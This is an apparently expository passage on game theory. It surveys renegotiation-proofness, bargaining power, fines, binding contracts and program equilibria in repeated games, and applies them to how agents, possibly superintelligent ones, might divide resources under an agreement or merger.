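A supporter of the stability claim could fairly object that this isn't what people usually mean by renegotiation. When a strong party reopens a bad deal, it demands a larger share and refuses to cooperate until it gets one, rather than looking for a change that benefits everyone. In Farrell and Maskin's equilibrium, refusing to cooperate counts as cheating, and B responds by punishing A instead of bargaining. Miller and Watson model the negotiations explicitly in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* because, as they note, renegotiation-proof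 equilibria leave the players no surplus to negotiate over and so give bargaining power no role. The prisoner's dilemma therefore shows that both players' desire for efficiency is not enough to make the terms reflect their relative power, but it doesn't prove that A would put up with 0.1 in practice.

### Why the limits differ from game to game

Renegotiation restricts the terms more in other games. In each game in the table, the two players have identical options and payoffs, but the efficient agreements they can sustain range from all those above the minimax payoffs to none, depending on the game. The shares are fractions of the largest total the players can earn.

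| Game | Efficient agreements that pass the weak test | Efficient agreements that pass the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player gets more than 0 | The same |
| Cournot duopoly | Each firm gets more than 1/9 | Each firm gets more than 1/4 |
| Advertising | Each firm gets at least 1/3 | The same |
| Bertrand duopoly | Each firm gets more than about 0.318 | None |
| Variant of stone-scissors-paper | None | None |

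Since the players are equally strong in every case, relative strength can't explain the differences. They come from what the punisher earns while punishing.

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms each decide how much to produce. In Farrell and Maskin's example, production is free and the price is 2 minus the total output. The firms' combined profit is highest, at 1, when they produce 1 unit between them and sell it at a price of 1. Firm 2 could reduce firm 1's profit to zero by producing 2 units, which would push the price down to zero. But firm 2 would then earn nothing either, so both firms would want to end the punishment.

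Firm 2 must earn at least as much from punishing firm 1 as it does from the agreement. Suppose firm 1 has to shut down for a while, and firm 2 produces 4/3 units. The price is then 2/3 and firm 2 earns 8/9. If firm 1 defied the punishment, its best choice would be to produce 1/3 of a unit, which would earn it 1/9. This punishment can therefore support any efficient agreement that gives firm 1 more than 1/9. If firm 2 produced more, it would hold firm 1 to an even lower profit, but it would earn less than 8/9 itself and would want to end the punishment early if the agreement gave it more.

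The strong test is harder to pass because firm 2's extra output during the punishment cuts the firms' joint profit to 8/9, and both could gain by switching to an efficient agreement. So the punishment has to be efficient too, with total output staying at 1. If firm 2 produces all of it, firm 1 can earn 1/4 by defying the punishment. The agreement therefore has to give each firm more than 1/4.

In a Bertrand duopoly, firms choose prices and customers buy from the cheaper one. If firm 2 charged a predictable price while punishing firm 1, firm 1 could charge slightly less and take almost all of firm 2's profit, so firm 2 has to choose its price at random. Farrell and Maskin calculate that if random prices prevent firm 1 from earning more than x, firm 2 can earn at most x(1 − ln x). With a total profit of 1, firm 2's agreed share is 1 − x when firm 1's is x. The punishment works only if x(1 −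 ln x) is greater than 1 − x, which requires x to be above about 0.318. Random prices also waste some of the profit, and when the firms are patient, no equilibrium passes the strong test.

These limits depend partly on whether firms must set prices in whole cents, which hardly affects how much they can hurt each other. According to *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (2007), the weak test eliminates no relevant equilibrium outcome if the firms can choose only from a discrete set of prices.

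The advertising game shows that a powerful weapon may be of limited use. Each firm can run a large campaign, a small one, or a dirty one that turns a rival's large campaign against it. The firms earn the largest total, 3, when one runs a large campaign and the other a small one, and all of it goes to the firm with the large campaign. If firm 1 runs a large campaign and firm 2 responds with a dirty one, firm 1 loses 2 and firm 2 earns 2. Firm 1 could avoid the loss by running a small campaign, but it would earn nothing.

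Firm 2 can therefore hold firm 1's profit to zero while earning 2 itself. But it can't sustain an agreement that gives it 2.5 of the 3 units. If firm 1 broke that agreement, firm 2 would earn only 2 by punishing it, so both firms would prefer to return to the original terms. The same punishment can support an agreement that gives each firm 1.5.

The last game is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets nothing, and both get nothing if they choose the same object. If they choose at random, each expects 1/3 per round. They could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win. Without renegotiation, patient players could sustain this by threatening to go back to random play, but carrying out the threat would leave both of them worse off.

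In this game no punishment is good for the punisher and bad for the cheater. Suppose player 2 is punishing player 1 and chooses stone 50% of the time, more often than anything else. Player 1 can win half of the rounds by always choosing paper. Player 2 can't win more than half, because only one option beats whatever player 1 chooses, and player 2 chooses no option more than half the time. Whatever the punisher does, the cheater can get at least as much by resisting as the punisher gets by punishing. By the theorem's two conditions, neither player's agreed payoff can then be lower than the other's, so the payoffs have to be equal after every history. They also have to stay the same from one history to another, since no history can be worse for both players than another. The players therefore can't punish cheating, and are left with 1/3 each.

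In the stone-scissors-paper game, every efficient agreement fails the weak test, including the even split that would match the players' equal power. But Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient agreement that passes, if the players are patient enough. Changing the stone-scissors-paper payoffs very slightly is enough to produce one.

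Power does set a floor on payoffs in all of these games, because no player will accept less than its minimax payoff. The exit reading of the stability claim predicts the same floor. Any further restriction depends on whether each player has a punishment it would want to carry out.

### Fines

When two agents can transfer resources, a simple punishment of this kind is for the cheater to pay the victim. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, study two players who receive a fixed amount of wealth in every round and can give any of it to each other. They assume that wealth is worth the same to both players and that each player's wealth is more than three times the largest gain or loss in the underlying game.

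Under these conditions, if the players are patient enough, every efficient division that gives both more than their minimax payoffs is strongly renegotiation-proof. Baliga and Evans conclude that renegotiation-proofness can't be used to choose among efficient agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where the largest total is 4, the players could sustain payoffs of 3.9 for one and 0.1 for the other.

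A fine alone isn't enough to deter cheating, because a player who cheats can also refuse to pay. In Baliga and Evans's equilibrium, a cheater pays a fine for one round while both players take actions that are bad for the cheater. They then return to efficient play, but on new terms that permanently leave the cheater with little more than its minimax payoff. The cheater pays because refusing would restart the punishment. The other player then gets almost the whole surplus, so it has no reason to restore the old terms.

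Baliga and Evans consider the objection that a player might reject such a harsh settlement as unfair, even if doing so lowered its own payoff, but they assume that players care only about their own payoffs. They also admit that players who sometimes cheated by accident might prefer a slightly inefficient arrangement that never required punishment.

In the example of the war over 100 units, a fine can solve the renegotiation problem. Suppose that after A seizes 90 units, B can guard the next prizes well enough to prevent another surprise seizure. B demands that A accept 40 units instead of 50 in each of the next five periods. If A refuses, they fight over that period's prize and the five periods start again. Fighting is worth 48 units to A.

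A gets 290 units (90 + 5 × 40) by cheating and paying the fine, compared with 300 from six periods of even division. If A values each period at least 96% as much as the one before, it prefers not to cheat, and it would pay the fine if it did. B gets 60 units in each period of the punishment, so it wouldn't agree to stop early. The punishment wastes nothing, so the agreement also passes the strong test. A similar fine would deter B, which expects only 32 units from fighting.

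The same approach works for any division that gives A more than 48 units and less than 68, as long as the agents are patient enough. Renegotiation-proofness therefore rules out no division in the interior of the bargaining set. But if B couldn't guard the prize, A could seize 90 units again instead of paying the fine. B could hold A below 50 only by fighting almost every time, which would leave B with far less than 50. An even split would then fail the weak test, even though the odds and costs of war are unchanged.

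### Disagreements about the definition

All of these results assume that players will cancel any punishment that hurts them both. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, Pearce (1987) instead argued that it makes no sense for players to abandon a punishment for a new plan if that plan would at some point require a punishment they would again want to cancel by restarting the plan.

The stone-scissors-paper game shows the difference. Suppose the players take turns winning, and if either cheats, they play at random for seven rounds before taking turns again. A player can gain 1 by winning when it is supposed to lose, but it then loses an average of 1/6 in each of the seven rounds, so cheating is unprofitable. After someone has cheated, both players would like to skip the seven rounds and go back to taking turns, but taking turns depends on the threat of those rounds. If they skip them now, they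 can expect to skip them next time, and the threat will no longer deter cheating. On Pearce's view, the punishment is therefore credible even though it hurts both players.

Pearce allows a plan to contain continuations that are worse for both players than others, as long as every alternative plan also has one at least as bad. According to Farrell and Maskin, he shows that the loss from renegotiation disappears as players become more patient. This is easy to see with the seven rounds, which barely change the long-run average payoff of a player who cares about thousands of rounds.

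The choice between these definitions depends partly on psychology or, for superintelligent agents, on how they would reason. Farrell and Maskin's players treat each fresh start as an isolated decision, while Pearce's treat it as evidence about what they will do in future. Neither approach accounts for the balance of power between the players.

Farrell and Maskin also think their own strong test may be too strict. An equilibrium fails it if both players would prefer some weakly renegotiation-proof alternative. But that alternative may not be credible either, because the players might later want to abandon it for a third plan. Bernheim and Ray deal with this by comparing whole sets of equilibria, and at least one set always survives the comparison. A set can survive even if another set contains something better for both players, as long as the first set can be used to undermine the other in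 return, directly or through a chain of such comparisons.

Bernheim and Ray also found that, in the prisoner's dilemma with moderately patient players, sometimes only cyclical behaviour is consistent in their sense. Ray's notes contain a simpler example of a cycle, in which a lender makes a series of loans to a borrower. To add some numbers, suppose that the interest rate is 10% and that a borrower who defaults suffers a penalty worth 110. In the last round, the lender can safely lend 100, since the borrower then owes 110, which is no more than the penalty. The borrower can invest in a good project with a net return of 32% or a bad one with a net return of 10%. The lender chooses the project but gets the same interest either way.

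This gives the lender a credible threat. If the borrower defaults in the second-last round, the lender will insist on the bad project in the last round, which costs the borrower another 22 and the lender nothing. The lender can therefore lend 120 in the second-last round. By the same reasoning, it can lend 144 in the third-last round and 172.8 in the fourth-last.

Now suppose that the bad project can't absorb a loan of more than 150. In the round with the 172.8 loan, switching to the bad project would also reduce the lender's interest, so both sides would want to cancel the threat. One round earlier, the lender therefore has no credible threat beyond the original penalty and can lend only 100. Over eight rounds, the loans are 172.8, 144, 120, 100, 172.8, 144, 120 and 100. They rise and fall even though the penalty for default and both sides' options within each round stay the same.

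Other economists have given the original agreement more authority. Peter DeMarzo assumed that any player can insist on returning to it at any time. A proposal to cancel a punishment then succeeds only if every player will keep benefiting from the change. He found that, under this assumption, patient players in a class of two-player games can sustain any payoffs above their minimax payoffs. In a merger, the equivalent would be a shared understanding that the founding terms apply unless both parents continue to accept the new ones.

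### A mistake in the proof

The proof of Farrell and Maskin's first theorem contained an error that went uncorrected in print for 30 years. Some average payoffs are impossible to get from any single pair of actions, so the players have to alternate between outcomes without ever reaching a point at which both would prefer to be at another stage of the plan. Farrell and Maskin claimed that the players could always do this by randomising independently. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) gives a counterexample with only two actions for each player. Farrell and Maskin's construction would have required the players to coordinate their random choices, for example by watching the same coin toss.

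Günther repaired the proof without changing the theorem's conditions. The published correction, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019), instead proves the result under slightly stronger conditions. The mistake affects only the claim that the conditions are sufficient, so it doesn't weaken the argument that agreements without suitable punishments fail.

The lopsided agreement in the prisoner's dilemma is also safe, because the players alternate between two efficient outcomes and never need to randomise. In the Cournot example, the firms can get any efficient division by producing the same quantities in every round.

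### More than two players

Farrell and Maskin say that all their results extend to three or more players, but they doubt that the definitions still make sense in that case. Two players can agree to change the plan only if both consent, whereas in a larger group two players might make a new deal without the others. Baliga and Evans limit their analysis to two players for the same reason, as does Ray.

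Suppose that A, B and C share 99 units equally in every period, and that C has to give A and B 10 units each as punishment for cheating. A and B both gain from the punishment, so the three will never agree unanimously to cancel it. But C could instead offer A 15 units to help it resist B. A would then get 48 units instead of 43, and C would keep 18 instead of 13. If A and C together could prevent B from collecting its fine, the punishment would fail even though it passes the test for unanimous renegotiation. This depends on what A and C can do against B. In larger groups, the power of coalitions can therefore limit the terms in a way that the two-player definitions don't capture.

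## Where bargaining power enters when renegotiation is modelled explicitly

In the lopsided prisoner's dilemma agreement, A earned only 0.1 units per round, so it might refuse to cooperate until B offered more. Whether this would work depends on who can propose new terms and what happens if the other player refuses them. Economists have modelled refusals differently and reached opposite conclusions about whether bargaining power affects the terms.

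### Equal power by assumption

*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) considers only symmetric games and assumes that the players have equal bargaining power. It takes this to mean that a player can object to a continuation if some other self-enforcing agreement would always give every player more than the objector would get, whatever had happened before.

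Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma value each round 90% as much as the one before. They could agree to cooperate and to answer any cheating with one round of mutual defection. A cheater would gain 1 unit and lose 2 in the next round, so neither would cheat. If we average payoffs over time and give later rounds less weight, each player expects 2 per round while they cooperate and 1.8 when a punishment begins. Neither player ever expects less than 1.8 under this agreement, so A can object to one that gives it 0.1.

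A cheater could also object to having to cooperate for a round while the other player defects, because its average payoff would fall to 1.7. Farrell and Maskin's tests allow that punishment and rule out mutual defection. The test here ranks the two the other way, because it depends on how badly the worst-off player does. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti show that if players can observe each other's actions, then under modest assumptions the equilibria that survive all such objections treat the players identically after every history.

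This gives equal players equal terms only because the model assumes they have equal bargaining power. In a 1989 version of the article, the three economists wrote that they had no satisfying theory of bargaining power, but that it was presumably equal in a symmetric game, whatever its source. That assumption doesn't help when one agent has a 60% chance of winning a war and the other has a 40% chance.

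### Splitting the gain over disagreement

Miller and Watson allow for unequal bargaining power. In their model, two players who can pay each other hold talks at the start of every period:

1. The players' past behaviour determines how they will act in this period if the talks fail. In that case, they make no payments.
2. One player, chosen at random, proposes a plan and a payment. A player's bargaining weight is its chance of being chosen.
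3. The other player accepts anything at least as good for it as disagreement. The proposer therefore picks the plan with the largest total that they can sustain, and takes the whole gain over disagreement. On average, each player gets its disagreement payoff plus its bargaining weight times the gain.
4. The players act. What they do determines what will happen if the next talks fail, so a player who cheats enters those talks in a worse position.

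Miller and Watson call the result a contractual equilibrium. The players may plan to act wastefully if they disagree, but they never carry out these plans because the talks always succeed. Both players are free to cancel a harmful punishment, but the cheater has to pay for the cancellation.

Bargaining weights differ from both merger weights and power. A strong agent could have a low bargaining weight because it has few chances to make proposals. What the agents can do to each other without an agreement affects their disagreement payoffs, not their bargaining weights.

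Suppose A has cheated in the prisoner's dilemma. If the next talks fail, A is supposed to cooperate while B defects, which gives A −1 and B 3. A will do this only if it expects better terms later that are worth at least 1 unit today, and these come at B's expense. Disagreement is therefore worth 0 to A and 2 to B. If they agree to cooperate, they earn 4 between them, which is 2 more than under disagreement. With equal bargaining weights, they split the extra 2 units evenly, so A gets 1 and B gets 3.

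If B has cheated, disagreement is worth 2 to A and 0 to B. The table shows what A gets in each case if the players are patient.

| A's bargaining weight | A's payoff per round after A cheats | A's payoff per round after B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.8 |

These are A's lowest and highest payoffs in a contractual equilibrium. With equal weights, nobody can hold A to 0.1. Baliga and Evans also let the players pay each other but don't model refusals, and they found that patient players could sustain a division of 3.9 to 0.1.

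In their article, Baliga and Evans mention bargaining power only when noting an exception to the Coase theorem, according to which people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whatever their relative power. This isn't quite true in their model if one player can dictate the initial agreement. That player's favourite equilibrium begins by punishing the other as if it had already cheated, which wastes part of the first round's total payoff. The waste becomes negligible as the players become more patient.

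Miller and Watson's model still allows a wide range of terms. With equal weights, the original agreement could give A anything from 1 to 3 units, depending on what would have happened if the first talks had failed. In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, Miller and Watson (2023) note that players who have never reached an agreement must get this fallback from outside the relationship, for example from a social norm.

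### Too much bargaining power

Bargaining weights can also change the total the players divide. Suppose that in every round, A can do a job that costs it 4 units and is worth 10 to B. B pays in advance, and no court will make A do the work. Both value each round 80% as much as the one before, so 1 unit in every future round is worth 4 units today.

If A has always done the agreed work, the fallback is that A does nothing. An agreement then creates a gain of 6 units, and A's bargaining weight determines its share. If A took the last payment without working, the fallback is that A works unpaid for one round to restore its good standing. This is already efficient, so an agreement creates no gain to share. A's later good standing is worth just enough to make up for the unpaid work, so being in bad standing is worth zero to A.

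A will do the job only if its good standing is worth at least the 4 units that the work costs.

| A's bargaining weight | Most A can expect per round | Value today of A's good standing | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 18 | 6 |

When A has 10% of the bargaining weight, it doesn't work and both players get nothing. B would promise A more than 0.6 units per round, but A knows that B will use its stronger bargaining position again in the next talks. B gets 4.5 units per round with 75% of the bargaining weight and nothing with 90%. A dominant parent in a merger might have the same problem if the successor needed continuing contributions from the weaker parent. The dominant parent might have to give up some of its ability to reopen the terms before the weaker parent would contribute.

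What the players do when talks fail matters as much as their bargaining weights. If A did nothing after failed talks whether it had worked or cheated, it would get the same terms either way, so it would never work. The published version of the theory, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013), concludes that the best play under agreement generally requires the players to play suboptimally under disagreement.

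Unequal bargaining weights can also help. Suppose two players, A and B, can divide 10 units by agreement and have two possible fallbacks, one worth 2 to each player and the other worth 0. With equal weights, they split the 10 units 5-5 under either fallback, so switching fallbacks doesn't punish anyone. If A has 75% of the weight, it gets 6.5 with the better fallback and 7.5 with the worse one, so switching rewards one player and punishes the other. In an early draft, Miller and Watson conjectured that in symmetric games the total is highest when one player has all the bargaining weight.

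### Penalising the proposer

Miller and Watson assume that nobody gets blamed when talks fail. Safronov and Strulovici found in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a Northwestern University working paper, that without this assumption players can remain stuck with terms both would like to change.

A later version, *Contestable Norms* (2018), gives the example of two coworkers, Ann and Bob, who each get 0.5 now and could each get 1 if they cooperated. Suppose both understand that if Ann proposes cooperation and Bob refuses, they will switch to an arrangement worth 2 to Bob and nothing to Ann. Bob would refuse, so Ann doesn't propose it. If Bob would be penalised in the same way, he doesn't propose cooperation either. After a refusal, Ann couldn't negotiate her way out of the penalty, because Bob would already be getting as much as he could.

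In the model, at most one player gets a chance to propose at the end of each round, and the players carry out what they agree. They are patient and fully informed, so misunderstandings and broken promises can't explain why the bad terms last. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to a dictatorship in which citizens reward anyone who reveals a plot and punish whoever suggested it, without the dictator having to do anything.

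How bad the terms can be for a player depends on how far the players' interests conflict. Suppose A's minimax payoff is 10 units. Among the efficient outcomes that give A at least that much, suppose the one B likes best gives A 30. A can always propose this outcome, and B can't do better by refusing. If chances to make proposals are frequent, A is therefore guaranteed almost 30. B has a similar guarantee, and any feasible terms that give both players more than their guarantees can last.

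A's guarantee is lower if such chances are rare. Let q be the average number of chances the two players get in total during a delay that cuts a payoff's present value by about 63%. When the rounds are short, A's payoff must be at least 10 + 20q/(2 + q), which is 20 units if q is 2 and 28 if q is 18.

A player who can propose more often is guaranteed a higher payoff, and a player who can never propose is guaranteed only its minimax payoff. Bargaining power therefore sets a minimum on what a player receives, much as an outside option does. In the prisoner's dilemma, proposing more often doesn't raise A's guarantee, because B's favourite efficient outcome gives A zero, which is also A's minimax payoff. So the agreement that gives A 0.1 can last however often A can propose a better one.

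Payments between players can protect inefficient agreements as well as efficient ones. If two players want to coordinate on the same outcome and can't pay each other, they can't penalise one without hurting the other, so only the efficient outcome lasts. With payments, they can fine anyone who proposes a change and give the money to whoever refuses it, so an inefficient agreement can last too.

### Shares that match the gain from cheating

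In later work, Safronov and Strulovici do arrive at a single division. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) describes two rules they impose. The players return to efficient cooperation whenever they get a chance to renegotiate, and they renegotiate as often as they can without making cheating worthwhile. The second rule keeps punishments as short as possible.

As a simplified example, suppose that A and B divide 100 units per round, and that A could gain 120 units once by cheating and B could gain 80. After anyone cheats, both get nothing for a fixed number of rounds. If we ignore discounting, a punishment of four rounds deters A as long as its share is at least 30, and deters B as long as its share is at least 20. They could divide the other 50 units however they liked. With a punishment of two rounds, A needs at least 60 and B at least 40, so only a 60-40 division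 works. A punishment of one round couldn't deter both.

The players' shares are therefore proportional to what they could gain by cheating. If we count the ability to betray a partner as power, this supports the single-point reading of the stability claim. Dividing the gains this way also gives the players bad incentives. Safronov points out that a firm in a cartel may invest in cheaper production to make undercutting its partners more profitable. A member of a joint project may avoid becoming more efficient, because lowering its cost of contributing would also lower what it saves by shirking.

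The result applies only to two-player games in which cooperation depends on a punishment that hurts both players. It doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, or to punishments that require players to choose their actions at random. Safronov acknowledges that players might not follow the two rules, but defends them on the grounds that they lead to a unique, testable prediction.

### Whether a refusal carries blame

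Miller and Watson (2023) show that even if the players carry out every credible agreement they reach, all of the original equilibria can survive, because players can still reward a refusal. For example, an employer entitled to make a final offer to a worker may gain nothing from this right. To rule out rewards for refusing and penalties for proposing, Miller and Watson assume "no-fault disagreement", which means that what happens after a refusal can't depend on who made the proposal or what it was, though it can still depend on how the players behaved in earlier periods.

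This assumption isn't always enough to make bargaining power matter. When Safronov and Strulovici add it to their model, frequent renegotiation eliminates most of the waste but doesn't determine how the players divide the payoffs. If the players also ignore proposals that would barely benefit the proposer, A can still end up with 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Their version of the game has no side payments, so the outcome when A cooperates and B defects is already efficient, and the players have nothing to gain from renegotiating. With side payments, they could earn 4 units in total instead of 2, and bargaining weights determine how they divide the difference.

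Established terms can also have protections unrelated to either side's power. Under Peter DeMarzo's rule, described earlier, any player can insist on returning to the original agreement. Safronov and Strulovici list his model, and another by the economist Geir Asheim, alongside earlier work that compares equilibria instead of modelling proposals and refusals. They argue that a norm needs rules for changing its own rules. A constitution that bans all amendments is stable but can preserve bad terms forever. Easier amendments tend to make the terms more efficient but less stable, and under simple majority voting there may be no lasting norm. With more than two players, a norm may also have to stop groups from breaking away. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies how promises and punishments can do this.

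Past agreements could also lose their force. Goldlücke and Kranz, in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Holdup*, assume that in each period there is some chance that the parties negotiate again and treat earlier informal agreements as bygones. A renegotiated merger would then reflect the parents' bargaining positions at the time of the new negotiation, whatever they had originally agreed.

Bargaining power affects the division in Miller and Watson's model because they assume that failed talks are wasteful and that refusals carry no blame. They support the first assumption with evidence that negotiations often involve costly delays, strikes and lockouts. Their main argument for the second is that, without it, talks needn't affect what the players do. That gives economists who study bargaining a good reason to adopt the assumption, but it doesn't show that real agents would behave that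 way. Two superintelligent agents that wanted their original terms to last could adopt a norm of penalising anyone who tried to reopen them. The bargaining weights are also assumed, since the model doesn't explain why one player gets more chances to make proposals than the other.

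## The case that binding commitments can hold any acceptable division

A binding agreement stays in force even if one party becomes dissatisfied, whereas a party to a self-enforcing agreement can always stop cooperating. The parties can change a binding agreement only together, so a party that wants better terms, however much stronger it has become since signing, needs the consent of the party that benefits from the existing ones.

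### Changes that need both signatures

Suppose A and B have signed a binding agreement to divide the 100 units 52-48. A would prefer 58-42 and asks B to change the terms. B would lose 6 units, so it refuses. A would refuse a change to 50-50 for the same reason. Since 52-48 is efficient, any change that helps one agent hurts the other, which can refuse.

Maskin and Moore (1999) make the same point about contracts in general in *Implementation and Renegotiation*. A move from one efficient outcome to another always leaves some party worse off, and that party will resist it. They assume that each party can insist on the existing contract, so nobody has to accept worse terms.

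The argument holds even if power shifts after the agents sign. If A's chance of winning a war rises from 60% to 90%, war would be worth 72 units to A, but A has given up the ability to start one. Binding agreements are therefore counterexamples to all three readings of the stability claim, including the exit reading. Power still limits which agreements the agents will sign. When A's chance of winning is 60%, A won't sign for less than 48 units and B won't sign for less than 32.

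An agent can also benefit from being able to make binding promises. In the century-long example, A's chance of winning was about to rise to 90%, and B attacked because A couldn't credibly promise it more than 28 units a year. If A can bind itself to a permanent 58-42 division, B has no reason to attack. A then gets 5,800 units over the century instead of the 4,800 it could expect from war.

### What the parties would still undo

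The parties will agree to a change if the existing terms waste something. Suppose a binding agreement divides 100 units, giving A 45 and B 35 and reserving 20 for defence against a third agent. If the third agent then disappears, both parties would like to divide the reserve.

In Maskin and Moore's model, the existing contract determines what the parties get if the new talks fail. If A and B follow Nash's solution, they split the 20 units in reserve equally and end up at 55-45. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it takes the whole reserve and the result is 65-35. Bargaining power affects only how the reserve is divided, so B keeps at least 35 in either case. What either agent could have expected from a war doesn't affect the outcome.

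The parties will also cancel punishments that hurt them both, as they do in repeated games without contracts. An enforceable contract doesn't prevent this, because the parties can agree to cancel the contract. Maskin and Moore use the example of a buyer and a seller to show the losses this can cause.

For example, suppose a seller can spend 40 to raise a good's value to the buyer from 40 to 100. The good is worth nothing to the seller, and no court can tell whether the seller improved it. They sign a contract that sets a price of 99 and lets the buyer refuse delivery. If they couldn't renegotiate, the buyer would accept only an improved good, so the seller would improve it.

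But the buyer can also refuse an improved good and then negotiate a new price. If the buyer and seller split the gain from trade equally, the price is 50 for an improved good and 20 for an unimproved one. The improvement would add 60 to the good's value and cost the seller 40, but it would raise the price by only 30, so the seller doesn't make it. Maskin and Moore prove that when both parties are indifferent to risk and split gains equally, no contract can return more than half of such an improvement's value to the seller.

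An outsider who can receive fines solves the problem. With the same numbers, the contract works as follows:

1. The seller announces whether the good is improved. If the seller says no, they trade at 40.
2. If the seller says yes, the buyer can agree and pay 100, or challenge the announcement. A challenge cancels the sale and costs the buyer 65, which goes to the outsider. The buyer and seller can then negotiate a new sale.
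3. If the good really is improved, a challenge leaves the buyer with 50 − 65 = −15. Agreeing leaves the buyer with zero, so the buyer agrees.
4. If the seller lied, agreeing would cost the buyer 60 and challenging costs only 45, so the buyer challenges. The seller ends up with 20 instead of the 40 it would have got for telling the truth.

The seller now earns 100 − 40 = 60 by improving the good and 40 by leaving it alone. The fine has to go to an outsider because the buyer and seller would never actually destroy the money. If the outsider secretly agreed to give it back, the scheme could fail, and economists disagree about whether a contract can rule that out.

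Hart and Moore had already studied a broader version of this problem in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). Contracts have gaps because the parties can't list every contingency in advance. The parties could try to fill the gaps with a procedure for revising the terms, but their ability to rescind the contract and write a new one severely limits what such a procedure can do.

In a merger, mutual consent therefore protects a fixed division of resources better than it protects incentives to contribute. Two parents could rely on a 52-48 division, but if each also had to do work it would rather avoid and that nobody could verify, the agreement might not get either of them to do it.

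Even this limit is disputed, because Maskin and Moore's results assume that parties can't commit never to renegotiate, and the two economists disagree about whether that is true. Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that fully rational parties should be able to make such a commitment, while Moore and Oliver Hart argued against this. If Maskin is right, superintelligent agents could commit not to renegotiate even wasteful punishments.

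### Programs that read each other

The consent argument assumes that agreements will be enforced. Program games show how agents might enforce them without a court. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players do this, their programs cooperate and, with the payoffs used earlier, each player earns 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

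The same method works in other games:

1. The players choose a target, which specifies an action for each of them. An action can be random, such as choosing between two moves with given odds.
2. They all submit the same program. It contains the target and, for each player, the actions the others would need to take to hold that player to its minimax payoff.
3. Each copy compares its own text with the other programs. If they all match, it plays its owner's part of the target.
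4. If one player's program is different, the others carry out the listed punishment against that player.

A player who submits a different program gets no more than its minimax payoff. The target is therefore an equilibrium if it gives every player at least that much. In the war over 100 units, two programs that divide the prize 52-48, and fight if their texts don't match, are in equilibrium. The same is true of programs that divide it 49-51 or 67-33. In the sabotage example, programs that can transfer resources could support any division from 20-80 to 90-10, including Nash's 55-45.

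Programs can carry out a punishment that hurts both players because they act before the players can cancel it. With programs, players can sustain efficient agreements in the variant of stone-scissors-paper, where players who could renegotiate were unable to sustain any. If the programs' texts match, A's program picks stone or paper with equal probability and B's always picks scissors, so someone wins every round and each player wins half the time. If the texts don't match, the remaining copy picks all three objects with equal probability, so the other player wins only a third of the time. By changing how often A picks stone, the players can support any division in which each wins at least a third of the time.

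Players who can read each other's programs may still fail to cooperate, because a player can always submit a program that ignores its opponent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any Nash equilibrium without random choices is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs that always take those actions. For example, if both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing its own program.

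### A lottery that neither side can rig

Tennenholtz's programs make their random choices independently, which limits what they can achieve. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a game in which each player can fight for a prize or relinquish it. Player A's payoff is listed first.

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
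| A relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee itself 2 by fighting. They earn the largest total, 10, when exactly one of them fights. If they choose independently, the best equal result they can expect is 3.125 each, which they get by each fighting with probability 5/8. If they could toss a coin to decide who gives up the prize, each would expect 5. But if one of them tosses the coin, the other has to trust the result.

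They can avoid this by each choosing a number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If A picks its number uniformly at random, every result is equally likely whatever B picks, so B can't bias it. The same is true with A and B swapped.

Suppose A fights and B relinquishes if the result is below 0.52, and they swap roles otherwise. A then expects 5.2 and B expects 4.8. The cutoff could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, since either player would rather fight than expect less than 2.

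Kalai and colleagues build this lottery into what they call commitment devices. Each player's device specifies a joint plan, a number for the lottery and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same plan, they use the lottery to carry it out. Otherwise, each player takes its fallback action, which in equilibrium holds the other to its minimax payoff. A player can also choose not to commit. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single collection of such devices can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs.

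Conditional commitments can contradict each other if the players don't design them carefully. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. The commitment devices that Kalai and colleagues propose avoid this problem because each responds to the other device, not to that device's action.

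In these theorems, as in the ordinary folk theorem, power determines the minimum each player gets but not how the rest is divided. The players still have to choose the same plan. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the buyer and seller would probably coordinate by talking first, but the theorem doesn't predict which contract they would choose.

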